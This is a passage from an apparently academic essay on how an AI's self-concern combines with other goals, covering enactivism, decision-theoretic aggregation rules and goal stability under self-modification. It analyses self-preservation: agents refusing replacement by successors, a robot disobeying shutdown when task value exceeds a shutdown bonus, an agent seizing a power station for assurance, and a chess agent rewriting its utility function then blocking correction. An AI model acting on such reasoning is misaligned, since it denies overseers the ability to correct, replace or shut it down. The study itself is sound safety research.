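If concern comes from self-maintenance, the other things that living beings want need explaining. The boldest explanation is that they all derive from self-maintenance. In the *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza says that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being. He calls this striving *conatus* and identifies it with the thing's essence. For him, human desire is this striving together with an awareness of it, and people judge things good because they desire them, not the other way round. He denies that anyone tries to preserve himself for the sake of something else, and attributes suicide to external causes that overpower the person. On this view, no part of the mixed goal is separate from self-maintenance. A mathematician, for example, loves theorems as a way of maintaining or increasing her own power to act.

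Spinoza's claim is awkward for an enactivist to rely on, though, because it says that everything strives to persist, including a stone or an unused robot. In *Life after Kant* (2002), Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela keep the single source of value but confine it to living things, describing survival as the "mother-value" of all values.

That metaphor can mean that all other values arose out of the need to survive, or that they matter, even now, only so far as they serve survival. If the second, stronger claim is true, the added-goal reply fails, because G would then be only a means to S. The historical claim does not harm the reply, because a desire that began as a means may no longer be one. Somebody who learned chess to earn a living may now play for love of the game, and may even neglect earning a living.

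Di Paolo himself seems to accept only the historical claim. He allows the "daughter-values" some autonomy and explains it by habit. Each time an animal does something in a certain way, it becomes more likely to do it that way again, so a pattern of behaviour can sustain itself somewhat as a metabolism does. Such a habit can outlive its usefulness and even threaten survival, as smoking does. Froese and Ziemke's definition of autonomy also leaves room for this, because it covers any network of interdependent processes that form a unit. Their examples include the nervous system and the immune system. One body may therefore contain several self-sustaining systems, and what sustains one of them need not keep the body alive.

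This is a large concession. Anyone who accepts that some habits work against survival must either give up the strictest version of the care argument or say that the significance of smoking still somehow comes from the wish to live. They can still make the weaker claim that nothing else can matter to a being that has never had its own existence at stake. The added-goal reply is compatible with this claim, provided that someone can make a machine whose own existence is at stake.

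### Meaning and ability

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean ability. If Parisi's robot finds water as reliably as a thirsty animal, then by Bostrom's standard it does not matter whether the robot is really thirsty. Similarly, Bostrom's sand-counter would still count the sand and resist anyone who got in the way even if it had a goal only in a figurative sense. Froese and Ziemke, by contrast, want artificial systems that help to explain natural minds, and they grant at the outset that the shortcoming they describe "might not be relevant" to an engineer or computer scientist.

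Later in the same paper, however, they go beyond this modest position and claim that constitutive autonomy would have practical advantages. An ordinary regulating device keeps a few variables within limits but does nothing to protect itself, so a thermostat with a damaged sensor fails. A self-producing system regulates its own organisation, including its regulating mechanisms, and should therefore be more robust. They also expect it to escape part of the relevance problem, because it would encounter its surroundings as helpful or harmful to itself from the start, rather than encountering bare facts and then having to work out which of them matter.

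These claims are about ability, so if they are true, the objection does bear on the orthogonality thesis. But there is little evidence for them. Froese and Ziemke present the robustness as a potential benefit, not as something they have observed in a machine. Robustness is also different from open-ended competence. Bacteria, for example, are very good at keeping themselves alive but can cope with little else.

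Machines without any such organisation have become very capable. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, judge large language models by conditions much like these and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. They argue that a language model is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own norms or goals, and only partly meets the requirement of being the source of its interaction with the environment. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" but insist that its abilities are real. Language models translate with an eye to context, explain jokes and pass tests of common sense, although the embodied tradition had long held that common sense resists being made explicit. These abilities may or may not amount to open-ended competence in the sense of the care argument, but they make it harder to assume that such competence must come from self-maintenance.

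So the enactivist faces a dilemma. If real concern adds nothing to what a machine can do, the orthogonality thesis is unaffected, because it is about ability. If concern adds something, it has a function, and a designer might find another way to perform that function. To rule this out, the enactivist has to show that only a self-maintaining system could perform it, and nobody discussed so far has shown that.

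### Doubts about the purposes of living things

Other critics question whether self-maintenance gives even an organism any purposes. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, compare the enactivists with Humberto Maturana, who developed the idea of autopoiesis with Varela. Maturana agrees that an organism is a circular system that produces itself, but he denies that it has goals, or that anything is good or bad for it, except from an observer's point of view.

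Villalobos and Ward agree with Maturana that if an organism is directed towards things in the world, something other than its circular organisation has to account for it. An animal's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes how it moves. We could say that this process begins with a sensation and ends with an action, but we could equally say that it begins with the action. The process has no definite start or end, as an arrow does, so it does not point towards anything.

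An enactivist will add that the bacterium responds to some features of its surroundings and ignores others. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame does too. The flame needs oxygen, but nitrogen and argon make no difference to it, and its burning changes the mixture of gases, which in turn affects the burning. Yet nobody thinks the flame values oxygen. Circularity and selective response may still produce purposes together, but since neither does so alone, Villalobos and Ward think enactivists need to explain why the combination would.

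The flame is a weaker counterexample to enactivists who require adaptivity, because it does not detect that it is going out and act to prevent it. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity only to set it aside. Adaptivity alone is not enough, however, since a thermostat also detects a drift and corrects it. The enactivist must again combine two conditions, this time regulation and self-production, and say that purposes appear when a system regulates the conditions of its own existence. This is a natural place to draw a line, but it does not explain why purposes appear there. Villalobos and Ward do allow that other grounds may yet justify talk of purposes in organisms.

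This criticism does not exactly support the added-goal reply. The reply grants that a capable mind needs self-concern, then argues that this concern is an added goal and does not restrict the mind's final goals. If self-maintenance produces no concern, the care argument's third premise loses much of its support, and there is no restriction for the reply to dispute.

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, think that concern has another source. They hold that an event matters to a system when the system recognises that the event bears on its goals, given what it can do and what its environment allows. They imagine a factory robot that welds panels to car doors and then fits the doors to cars. At first it only follows its program. Their algorithms would let it observe its own actions and learn what its behaviour seems to aim at, what each action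 requires and achieves, and which steps have to come first. For instance, it would learn that it must weld the panel before fitting the door, because it cannot reach the panel afterwards. It would then recognise that a broken welding station is bad for its goals and that a missing engine does not affect them.

They reply to Froese and Ziemke that a bacterium also follows rules, those of physics and chemistry, so if the meaning of a robot's behaviour is only in the observer's head, the meaning of the bacterium's is there too. They add that an organism doesn't really make itself from within, because it does not create the forces that drive its chemistry. This second argument fails because no enactivist thinks that organisms create the laws of nature. The first is much better, and Maturana would agree with it.

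Botelho and colleagues claim only "cold" concerns for their agents, which have the information that something matters to their goals but feel nothing about it. An enactivist will say that a list of discovered goals just adds more facts that need significance. A separate limit is that the agent's sensors deliver ready-made propositions, such as that one block is on top of another, so somebody has already decided what could be relevant. The work is a decent model of how a goal unrelated to survival could become the standard by which a machine judges events within that small world, but it does not show how the machine would manage outside it.

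### Adding an organisation instead of a term

A defender of the added-goal reply can also accept most of the objection and change what the designer adds. The designer would add a precarious organisation that maintains itself, instead of a term in a utility function. G would then belong to a system that already has a stake in the world.

Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, describes how such a system would differ from one with an added term. He imagines a computer that has to look after a patient and counts a detected heartbeat as success. It might install a device that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would see that the measure no longer tracked what it was for, and would run to the bedside. Spivak also imagines an AI that takes responsibility for its own servers. It would have to want them to be all right, not just track their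 condition well. Their decay would have to bother it, and repairing them would have to be an easier way to stop the bother than silencing the alarm. Spivak says he does not know how to specify this, but he bets that people will invent machines that care.

His example helps clarify the contrast between real and added concern, because the two lead to different behaviour when a measure no longer matches what it is meant to measure. The additive picture can handle the simplest cases. If S scores the agent's actual survival rather than the reading on a gauge, an agent that understands its situation gains nothing by tampering with the gauge. But a designer still has to define survival for a program that can copy itself, move to other hardware and rewrite its own code. On Spivak's account, caring about something includes being ready to find out that one's idea of its good was wrong, and a definition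 fixed in advance does not provide for that.

Suppose, then, that a theorem-prover sells its work and uses the money to rent the servers it runs on. It has no backups, and it stops for good when it cannot pay. Its activity now maintains the processes it depends on. If an engineer instead deleted any program that scored badly, the limit would come from outside, like the line on the table. Froese and Ziemke might still object that the theorem-prover only pays for its parts and does not produce them. But they require only that a system generate its own identity "at some level of description", and they report that enactivists disagree over whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be such a system.

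According to Froese and Ziemke, a designer must have no direct influence on the agent and can only arrange conditions under which an agent forms itself. This rules out designing the agent part by part. It also rules out artificial evolution, because someone must first roughly specify the individuals to select among. They call this the "hard problem" of enactive AI. It seems to defeat the repaired reply, because a designer who cannot specify the agent presumably cannot specify G.

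The orthogonality thesis, however, is about which minds are possible, not which ones people can deliberately create. Nobody specifies what a child will care about either, and children grow up to love many different things. Spivak observes that people cannot simply decide what matters to them, because their bodies, histories and relationships condition what holds their attention. Minds with very different histories could still end up with very different goals. If the repaired reply is right, it is a serious setback for people who hoped to choose an AI's goals, but it does little to weaken the thesis.

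### Whether an arbitrary goal could matter to such a system

Di Paolo remarks that people might have to convince a truly autonomous robot to take on a dangerous task. An ordinary robot goes where its operators send it, but an autonomous one already has something to lose, so an order alone would not make the task matter to it. If people can convince it, though, its own safety does not decide everything it does.

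They might do this by offering the robot electricity or spare parts. It would then accept the danger for the sake of its upkeep, and its final goal would not change. Or they might point out that the task serves something else the robot cares about for its own sake. But then the robot already has a further goal, and they have not explained where it came from. Although persuasion can extend a concern from one thing to another, it cannot easily explain the first concern beyond survival, so the enactivist has to turn to habit for that.

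Suppose the robot on the table now maintains itself in whatever way the enactivist demands. The rule about staying on one side still doesn't matter to it. If its only charger stood on that side, the rule would come to matter, but only as a means of survival. Suppose instead that keeping to the left becomes part of a habit, strong enough that crossing the line disrupts how the robot has learned to move around. The line would then matter to the robot itself, even without the charger, and even though the experimenter could have drawn it anywhere. This seems possible if Di Paolo is right about habits, and it is the best case for the repaired reply.

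Not every goal can arise through practice. A habit that quickly destroys its owner has no time to form, so a machine could hardly acquire a wish to be shut down this way. But it could acquire a taste for risky work, or for a kind of mathematics that slowly ruins it. G therefore doesn't have to serve survival, but the system has to survive long enough to acquire it.

Habit also fits some kinds of goal better than others. Repetition keeps a habit going whether or not the activity achieves anything. Someone with a habit of counting sand has to do the counting themselves, whereas Bostrom's sand-counter wants the sand counted and would hand the job to a faster machine without regret. Habit can more easily explain a mind that loves proving theorems than one that wants them proved, no matter by whom. Yet people do want some outcomes regardless of who brings them about, even though they are as precarious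 as any other animal. Parents, for example, want their children to flourish long after they themselves are dead. So a stake in one's own existence cannot rule such goals out, even if the theory of habits does not yet explain how anyone comes to have them.

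## How self-concern and another goal combine in decision theory

People who want to live and also want their children to flourish can usually choose between the two when they conflict. A parent might turn down a dangerous job at one wage but take it at a wage high enough to pay for the children's education. Decision theory gives conditions under which such choices are coherent, and a mind with self-concern, S, and some other goal, G, can meet all of them. How often S determines what the mind does depends on how the mind combines S with G.

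### Two ends and one utility function

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated four conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries, or gambles with known probabilities. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set them out formally. In plain words they are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
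- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets these conditions if and only if it acts as though it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's preferences fix the utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

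Suppose the best outcome for our theorem-prover is a thousand new theorems and fifty more years of existence, and the worst is no theorems and destruction today. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. If four hundred theorems followed by destruction today is as good as a 30% chance of the best outcome, and fifty years without a theorem is as good as a 45% chance, their utilities are 0.30 and 0.45, and the mind would choose the fifty years. Independence lets it replace any outcome inside a larger gamble with the equivalent chance of the best, so every prospect has a single utility. One function therefore describes all the mind's choices, even though it wants both theorems and continued existence for their own sake.

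A designer can also start from the utility function. An agent that maximises the expected value of (1 − w)·G + w·S meets all four conditions whatever G is, because each lottery gets a single number, the average over its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent with two final goals therefore need not contradict itself. This doesn't settle whether a machine with such a formula is concerned about anything, which Froese and Ziemke doubt.

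The theorem allows any rule that gives each outcome one number, so the mixture does not have to be a sum. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use the condition that the utility of two things splits into a sum if the agent's ranking of the options for each does not depend on the other. They apply this condition to a robot's preferences about its task and about being shut down. A theorem-prover satisfies the condition if it prefers more theorems to fewer whether or not it survives, and prefers surviving to not surviving however many theorems there are. A mind that valued theorems only while it existed to enjoy them would violate the condition.

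### When the two ends are not fully comparable

Completeness is the condition that a mind with two very different goals seems most likely to violate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods among four major challenges to expected utility theory. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of an agent that can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A theorem-prover could have such a gap between ten more years of existence and a hundred more theorems, so that offering it one more theorem would not make it prefer the theorems.

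No utility function describes this agent, and writers on AI safety have often assumed that it could therefore be exploited. The usual argument is the "money pump", the subject of Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose the agent holds the egg. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may swap the egg for the album. It also has no preference between the album and a slightly scratched version of the egg, so it may swap again. It then has a scratched egg when it could have kept an unscratched one.

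Thornley points out that the agent's preferences never forced it to make either swap. It can adopt the policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the perfect egg, it would then keep the album rather than take the scratched egg. It loses nothing by its own lights, because it did not prefer the scratched egg to the album. He also reviews the theorems that writers cite on this subject and finds none showing that an agent without a utility function will pursue strategies that are worse by its own lights. Some don't mention such strategies, and the one that comes closest assumes completeness. I think it follows that gaps between S and G would not by themselves make a mind incoherent in any sense that leaves it worse off by its own lights.

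John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes how such a mind might work. His example is an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and won't trade it for the other. It behaves like a committee with one member who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushroom, where any change needs both members' agreement. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any consistent preferences over finitely many options, even if those preferences are incomplete.

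If one member of the committee wants to survive and the other wants to prove theorems, neither goal dominates, but the agent rarely acts. Suppose a less reliable power supply would allow ten more theorems but raise the risk of destruction by 0.1 percentage points, while a safety inspection would lower the risk by one percentage point but result in one fewer theorem. The first member vetoes the power supply and the second vetoes the inspection, even though doing both would give the agent nine more theorems and a lower risk of destruction.

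Wentworth later withdrew his defence of incomplete preferences because of missed gains like this one. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author imagine sharing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy less than either and David likes it more than either. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, they will get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. An agent that completed its preferences between survival and theorems in this way would trade one for the other at a fixed rate, which is what the weight w provides.

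The bargain has weak points, most of which the paper lists. The committee members look ahead when they sign the bargain but not when they trade, and they may disagree about which offers are coming. The theorem-prover could also avoid the loss more simply by comparing whole plans. It would then see that taking the power supply and the inspection together is better on both counts, and it could accept the pair while keeping every gap in its preferences. The losses seem to come from vetoing one step at a time, not from the gaps. An agent with a mixed goal can therefore have incomplete preferences without being wasteful, but it has to plan ahead.

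### The price of a risk under a weighted sum

An agent with complete preferences would accept any risk to its existence in exchange for a large enough gain in its other goal. The theorems are published results, but the calculations about the theorem-prover from here on are illustrations derived algebraically from the stated assumptions.

Suppose the agent produces g units of G per year, values each further year of its existence at s, and expects to last L more years. Someone offers it B units of G, paid whether or not it survives, for doing something that has a probability p of ending it at once. If it declines, it can expect a total of L[(1 − w)g + ws]. If it accepts, it gains (1 − w)B and keeps the rest of its future with probability 1 − p. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by 1 − w shows that it accepts when

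B > pL[g + sw/(1 − w)].

The table gives the threshold for an agent that proves ten theorems a year (g = 10), values a year of existence as much as ten theorems (s = 10), expects fifty more years and faces a 1% risk.

| Weight on self-concern | Payment it must exceed, in theorems | Part that covers lost work | Part that covers self-concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 5.6 | 5 | about 0.6 |
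| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Even the agent with no self-concern would want something in return for taking the risk. It expects to prove 500 theorems in the rest of its existence, so a 1% chance of losing them lowers its expected total by five. This is instrumental self-preservation. Adding self-concern with a weight of 0.1 changes the threshold only slightly, so the two agents would respond differently only to an offer of between 5 and 5.6 theorems.

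The agents are easier to tell apart when the work would go on without them. If a replacement would continue at the same rate, the five theorems for lost work disappear from every row. The agent without self-concern will then take the risk for any gain in theorems, while the agent with a weight of 0.9 on self-concern still requires more than 45. The same arithmetic applies to a mind whose makers offer to replace it with a successor twice as productive. Accepting would mean giving up fifty years of existence for 500 extra theorems, and with these numbers the mind agrees only if its weight on self-concern, w, is below 0.5.

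Whether self-concern dominates depends on the offers as well as the weight. If people typically offer between 5 and 50 theorems for a 1% risk, the agent with a weight of 0.9 refuses nearly every offer because of its self-concern. The same agent accepts nearly every offer if people typically offer a thousand theorems for the same risk, and an observer might then think it cared little for itself.

The weight also has meaning only once the units are fixed. If a designer sets the value of a year of existence at 1,000 instead of 10, a weight of 0.01 makes sw/(1 − w) about 10, so the agent behaves almost exactly as it did with a value of 10 and a weight of 0.5. A designer who wants faint self-concern therefore has to consider the product of the weight and the value of a year, not just the weight.

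### When one end can grow without limit

A small weight on self-concern can also fail when the other goal has an upper limit and survival can continue far past it. Suppose the agent gains one unit each of G and S per year and could last a million years, but G can never exceed 1,000 units. G might be a list of a thousand theorems to prove. All of G is then worth 1,000(1 − w), and the whole possible life is worth 1,000,000w. The life is worth more whenever w/(1 − w) exceeds 0.001. A weight of 0.001 is just enough, giving 1,000 for the life and 999 for the theorems. An agent with that weight would choose to last a million years and prove no theorems rather than get every theorem and be destroyed today.

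The agent doesn't usually have to choose between the two goals, since it can finish the list and then go on existing. But once it has finished, only S affects its decisions, so any positive weight on S is enough to determine them all. For the remaining 999,000 years the agent does nothing except keep itself going. The long future also makes it very cautious during the first thousand years, because every risk it takes for a theorem endangers that future.

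If G is unbounded and self-concern is bounded, G can outweigh self-concern instead. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot that gets a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction. When the robot has many tasks, the combined value of finishing them can exceed the bonus. If the bonus is worth 100 and disobedience gains the robot up to 30 per task, it obeys when it has three tasks and may disobey when it has four. Similarly, a mind that assigns survival a fixed value, however long it lasts, will risk its existence for enough paperclips.

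A designer could limit self-concern by discounting the future. If each year of existence counts for 1% less than the year before, even an endless life is worth only 100 times its first year. An agent that could have all 1,000 units of G immediately would then choose them over an endless life as long as w is below about 0.91. The drawback is that the agent would barely care whether it exists in five hundred years.

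Self-concern need not make an agent careful if there is no limit on how much it values additional years. Suppose someone offers the agent a fair coin toss that ends its existence on tails and triples its remaining years on heads. The toss raises its expected number of years by half, so if it values every year equally, self-concern alone leads it to accept, and to accept again each time the offer is repeated. Accepting ten tosses multiplies its expected remaining years by almost 58 but leaves it less than one chance in a thousand of surviving them all. This result looks absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts unbounded value among the major challenges to expected utility theory. A designer who wants the agent to survive would have to make later years worth less than earlier ones, or use a different decision rule.

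### Strict priority for survival

One rule for combining self-concern with another goal, G, gives survival strict priority. The agent compares its options by how likely it is to survive under each, and considers G only when those chances are equal.

This violates continuity. Suppose the agent prefers surviving with ten theorems to surviving with five, and prefers either to destruction. Continuity requires some gamble between surviving with ten and destruction to be exactly as good as surviving with five for certain. But any gamble with a chance of destruction is worse than surviving with five, and a gamble with no such chance guarantees ten, which is better. Shakerinava and colleagues call this kind of preference "Safety First".

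The agent is still coherent in a weaker sense. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that meets the other three conditions acts as though each outcome had a list of utilities. It compares the expected values of the first item, then of the second if the first are equal, and so on, as a dictionary orders words by their letters. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to agents that make many decisions in a row. They prove that, under mild assumptions, such an agent is like an ordinary one in having a single fixed policy that is best from every starting point and doesn't require randomising.

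Giving survival strict priority also works better than giving it infinite value. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor choosing among three medicines that would all cure a patient but have different chances of killing them: 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. If death is infinitely bad, all three medicines are infinitely bad on average, so the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. A list of utilities avoids this because its first item is the risk of death, which the doctor can compare across the three medicines.

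The weakness of strict priority is that ties in safety are rare. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their theory with a small map on which an agent has four steps to collect rewards. From one square, it turns away from the high reward on the right because the left is safer. It goes for the reward only from another square, where the two directions are equally safe. The map has many squares with equal risks because they drew it that way. In the real world, nearly everything a theorem-prover does slightly changes its risk of ending. Running a processor hotter wears it out a little sooner, and answering a message slightly raises the machine's chance of being attacked. If two options look equally safe, the agent can always study them more closely to find out which is safer. So strict priority amounts to domination, and G almost never affects what the agent does.

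The agent might still prove theorems, for instance because customers pay for them and the money covers its electricity. But it would be proving them only to keep itself running, and would stop if tidying its server room were slightly safer than proving theorems.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend strict priority in a different case, where a robot should put obedience to shutdown instructions above any number of tasks. They argue that this works because the instruction is clear and its consequences are easy to model. They admit that a strict rule against killing would work less well. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot with that rule might refuse to drive to get a coffee. Survival is much more like the rule against killing than the shutdown instruction, because an agent can never be sure that an act is safe, though it can usually tell whether it is obeying an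 order.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) discusses moral theories that put one consideration above any amount of another. He argues that if this priority held only under certainty, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. The same problem arises if the rule is softened to apply only when death is certain. A theorem-prover with the softened rule would accept a 99.9% chance of destruction for enough theorems.

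A designer could also reverse the order and make survival the tie-breaker. The agent would then have self-concern for its own sake, as the care argument requires, and G would be intact. But self-concern would affect the agent's choices as rarely as the theorems did in the original order, so the doubt about very small weights applies even more strongly.

### A self-concern that is content with enough

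Between these extremes is an agent whose self-concern is satiable, meaning that it is satisfied once the risk is low enough. Suppose the limit is 1% a year. If the risk is higher than that, the agent reduces it before doing anything else. Once the risk is below the limit, the agent ignores S and acts only on G, so it counts risk only for the work it might lose, as a pure theorem-prover would.

Shakerinava and colleagues compare this rule with the other two by having an agent plan a route to a target past a dangerous area. Under a weighted sum, the agent cuts through part of the area if that saves enough distance. Under strict priority, it goes all the way round. Under a limit on risk, it cuts through the area as far as the limit allows and goes all the way round only if the limit is zero.

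The limit can be absolute or relative to the best the agent could achieve. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes methods of both kinds, and illustrates the relative kind, called slack, with a traveller who will accept a journey at most 20% slower than the fastest possible. If a war raises the lowest achievable risk to 3% a year, an agent with an absolute limit of 1% will work only on safety until the war ends, but an agent that accepts one percentage point more than the minimum can still do some work on theorems. In peacetime the two limits are nearly the same. If the agent could bring its risk close to zero by sealing itself in a bunker, either limit lets it stay outside and run a risk of about 1% a year.

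#### Small risks that add up

Huemer objects that under a rule with a risk limit, two acts can each be acceptable while the pair is not. In his example, a court convicts whenever the chance that the defendant is innocent is low enough, but over many trials it will almost certainly punish someone innocent. Similarly, a theorem-prover that accepted any act with a risk of destruction below 1% could perform a hundred acts at 0.9% each, and it would have only about a 40% chance of surviving them all.

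The agent can avoid this by setting a budget for the year or for its whole existence. Whether one act is acceptable then depends on what else the agent plans to do, which seems tolerable, since people treat money the same way. But a budget on probability has another odd consequence. Suppose the agent may take at most a 1% risk, and it is offered a job with a 2% risk and a large reward in theorems. It prefers a safe job with a small reward, because the risky one exceeds the limit. Yet if a coin toss decides which job it gets, the overall risk is exactly 1%, and the agent prefers the coin toss to the safe job. This violates independence, which requires an agent that prefers the safe job to the risky one to prefer it to the coin toss as well. Shakerinava and colleagues note that agents with such constraints violate both independence and continuity, and that their best policy may involve randomising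 and may depend on where they start.

The designer can keep all four conditions by making the agent content with a particular state of affairs instead of a particular probability. For example, the agent might value full batteries and three working backups but give no extra value to a fourth backup. Its utility function is an ordinary one that stops rising at that point. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) develop methods for a related family of objectives, including homeostatic regulation, in which an agent tries to keep certain quantities near a target.

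Smith suggests instead that an agent deciding which risks to ignore should consider how abnormal the bad outcome would be, not only how improbable. A theorem-prover could then ignore the chance that several independent safeguards fail at once for no reason, but still guard against a frayed cable that is no more likely to destroy it. He proposes this because ignoring risks merely for being improbable threatens to make the whole theory unstable.

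#### Making sure that enough is enough

An agent that is content in the safe range may still want to be certain that it is there and will stay there. It could buy a second set of sensors to check the first, then guard the sensors, then take over the power station in case the grid fails. Each step makes it slightly more certain, and there is always another step it could take. Goldstein and Robinson's machine that keeps checking its thousand paperclips has the same problem.

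This is a serious objection to an agent that maximises its probability of being within the limit. Its self-concern aims only at being within the limit, but it always wants more assurance that it is, so S dominates again. The objection is weaker against an agent that only requires its estimated risk to be below 1%, without also requiring a certain level of confidence in that estimate. If it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.4%, its overall risk is 0.8%, which is low enough that its self-concern gives it no further reason to buy better sensors.

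The designer also has to choose the period carefully. A 1% limit on the risk over a million years allows a risk of only about one in a hundred million per year, and an agent with that limit might well want the power station. A 1% limit for each year is much easier to meet, but it lets the agent accept a 0.9% risk every year, and at that rate the agent would probably not survive for more than a century or so.

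Even a well-designed limit applies only to S. If G is something like proving as many theorems as possible, the agent still has instrumental reasons to protect itself, and these can be as unlimited as G is. So a satiable self-concern can let G determine the agent's choices without making the agent any less eager to survive.

### A product of the two

The last rule multiplies the two goals, so the agent maximises the expected value of G × S, where G is the number of theorems it has ever obtained and S is 1 if it survives the next fifty years and 0 if it doesn't. Because the rule gives each outcome one number, it meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It does not meet Benavoli and colleagues' condition for a sum, since theorems are worth nothing to this agent if it doesn't survive.

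A new agent that expects to prove 500 theorems would want a little over five extra theorems to accept a 1% risk of destruction, almost the same as an agent with no self-concern. If it had already proved 10,000 and expected to prove 500 more, it would want about 106, because destruction would also wipe out the value of its past theorems. In general, to accept a probability p of destruction, it must gain more than p/(1 − p) times its expected total, past and future. For an even chance of destruction, the gain must more than double the total, and no gain would be enough for certain destruction. Self-concern therefore comes to dominate as the agent succeeds, under the same formula, and also when the risk is high. Under a weighted sum, by contrast, theorems already proved make no difference, and a large enough gain can outweigh even certain destruction.

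An agent that has proved no theorems and has no prospect of proving any gets zero whether it survives or not, so it is indifferent to its own destruction. A care theorist would probably object that this agent has no self-concern when it most needs something to get it started. If G can be negative, for instance because it subtracts points for false proofs, the agent may prefer destruction to surviving with a negative score.

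These results depend on where the designer puts the zero of G. If the designer adds a constant c to G, the agent maximises (G + c) × S, which equals G × S + c × S. The second term is plain self-concern, and its weight, c, does not depend on the theorems. With c at 1,000, even an agent with no theorems wants to survive, so a designer who thought they were only moving the zero would have given it a new final goal. The zero makes no difference in a weighted sum, because adding a constant to G raises the value of every outcome by the same amount.

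## Whether the mixture lasts under reflection, learning and selection

Every rule for combining self-concern, S, with another goal, G, assumes that the agent's goal stays as its designer left it. Through reflection, an agent that can rewrite itself might decide to change its goal. Through learning, it might come to want different things without deciding to. In a population, selection may let agents with one mixture outlast those with another, which changes the typical mixture without changing any agent's goal. These three processes work differently, and they do not all favour self-concern.

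### Judging a new goal by the old one

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that agents will protect their final goals. An agent that wants theorems proved in the future is more likely to get them if it still wants them then, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to that goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than survival. The argument covers only final goals, since an agent will drop an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better means.

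To apply this to a mixed goal, suppose our theorem-prover can live in one of three ways. The table gives invented scores for each way of life on theorems and survival, and the weighted sum of the two.

| Way of life | G | S | Total with w = 0.1 | Total with w = 0.5 | Total with w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 600 | 200 | 560 | 400 | 240 |
| Moderate | 500 | 400 | 490 | 450 | 410 |
| Cautious | 200 | 500 | 230 | 350 | 470 |

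With a weight of 0.5 on self-concern, the mind lives moderately, which scores 450 by its own mixed goal. By that same goal, a successor with a weight of 0.1 would score only 400 because it would live boldly, and one with a weight of 0.9 would score 350 because it would live cautiously. The result does not depend on these numbers, because the present mind already picks the life that scores highest by its own goal, and a successor that picks differently can at best equal that score. Reflection therefore gives the mind no reason to increase its self-concern or get rid of it.

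This works only if the mind judges its successors by its current goal. The successor with a weight of 0.1 would score its own bold life at 560, which is more than 450. A mind that judged each successor by that successor's own goal would therefore lower the weight, and would keep lowering it to zero, where the bold life scores 600. It would do better still with a goal that is fully satisfied whatever happens.

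Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a general version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both an action and the utility function it will use at the next step. They conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. They illustrate the danger with a chess-playing agent that enters its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function, one that always returns the maximum. After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing the function back. The agent has lost its original goal and in practice cares about little except staying as it is. This would look like domination by self-concern, although the agent values its survival only as a means to keeping its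 perfect score.

Ties leave a small gap in the argument. With the three lives in the table, any weight between one third and three quarters leads to the moderate life. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses deliberate changes within this range with a proof that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict gain by its present standards before doing so. But an agent would also have no reason to prevent its weight from drifting accidentally from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap narrows as the number of options grows, because a small change in the weight is then more likely to change a choice. An agent that expects unfamiliar choices has a reason to protect its exact weight.

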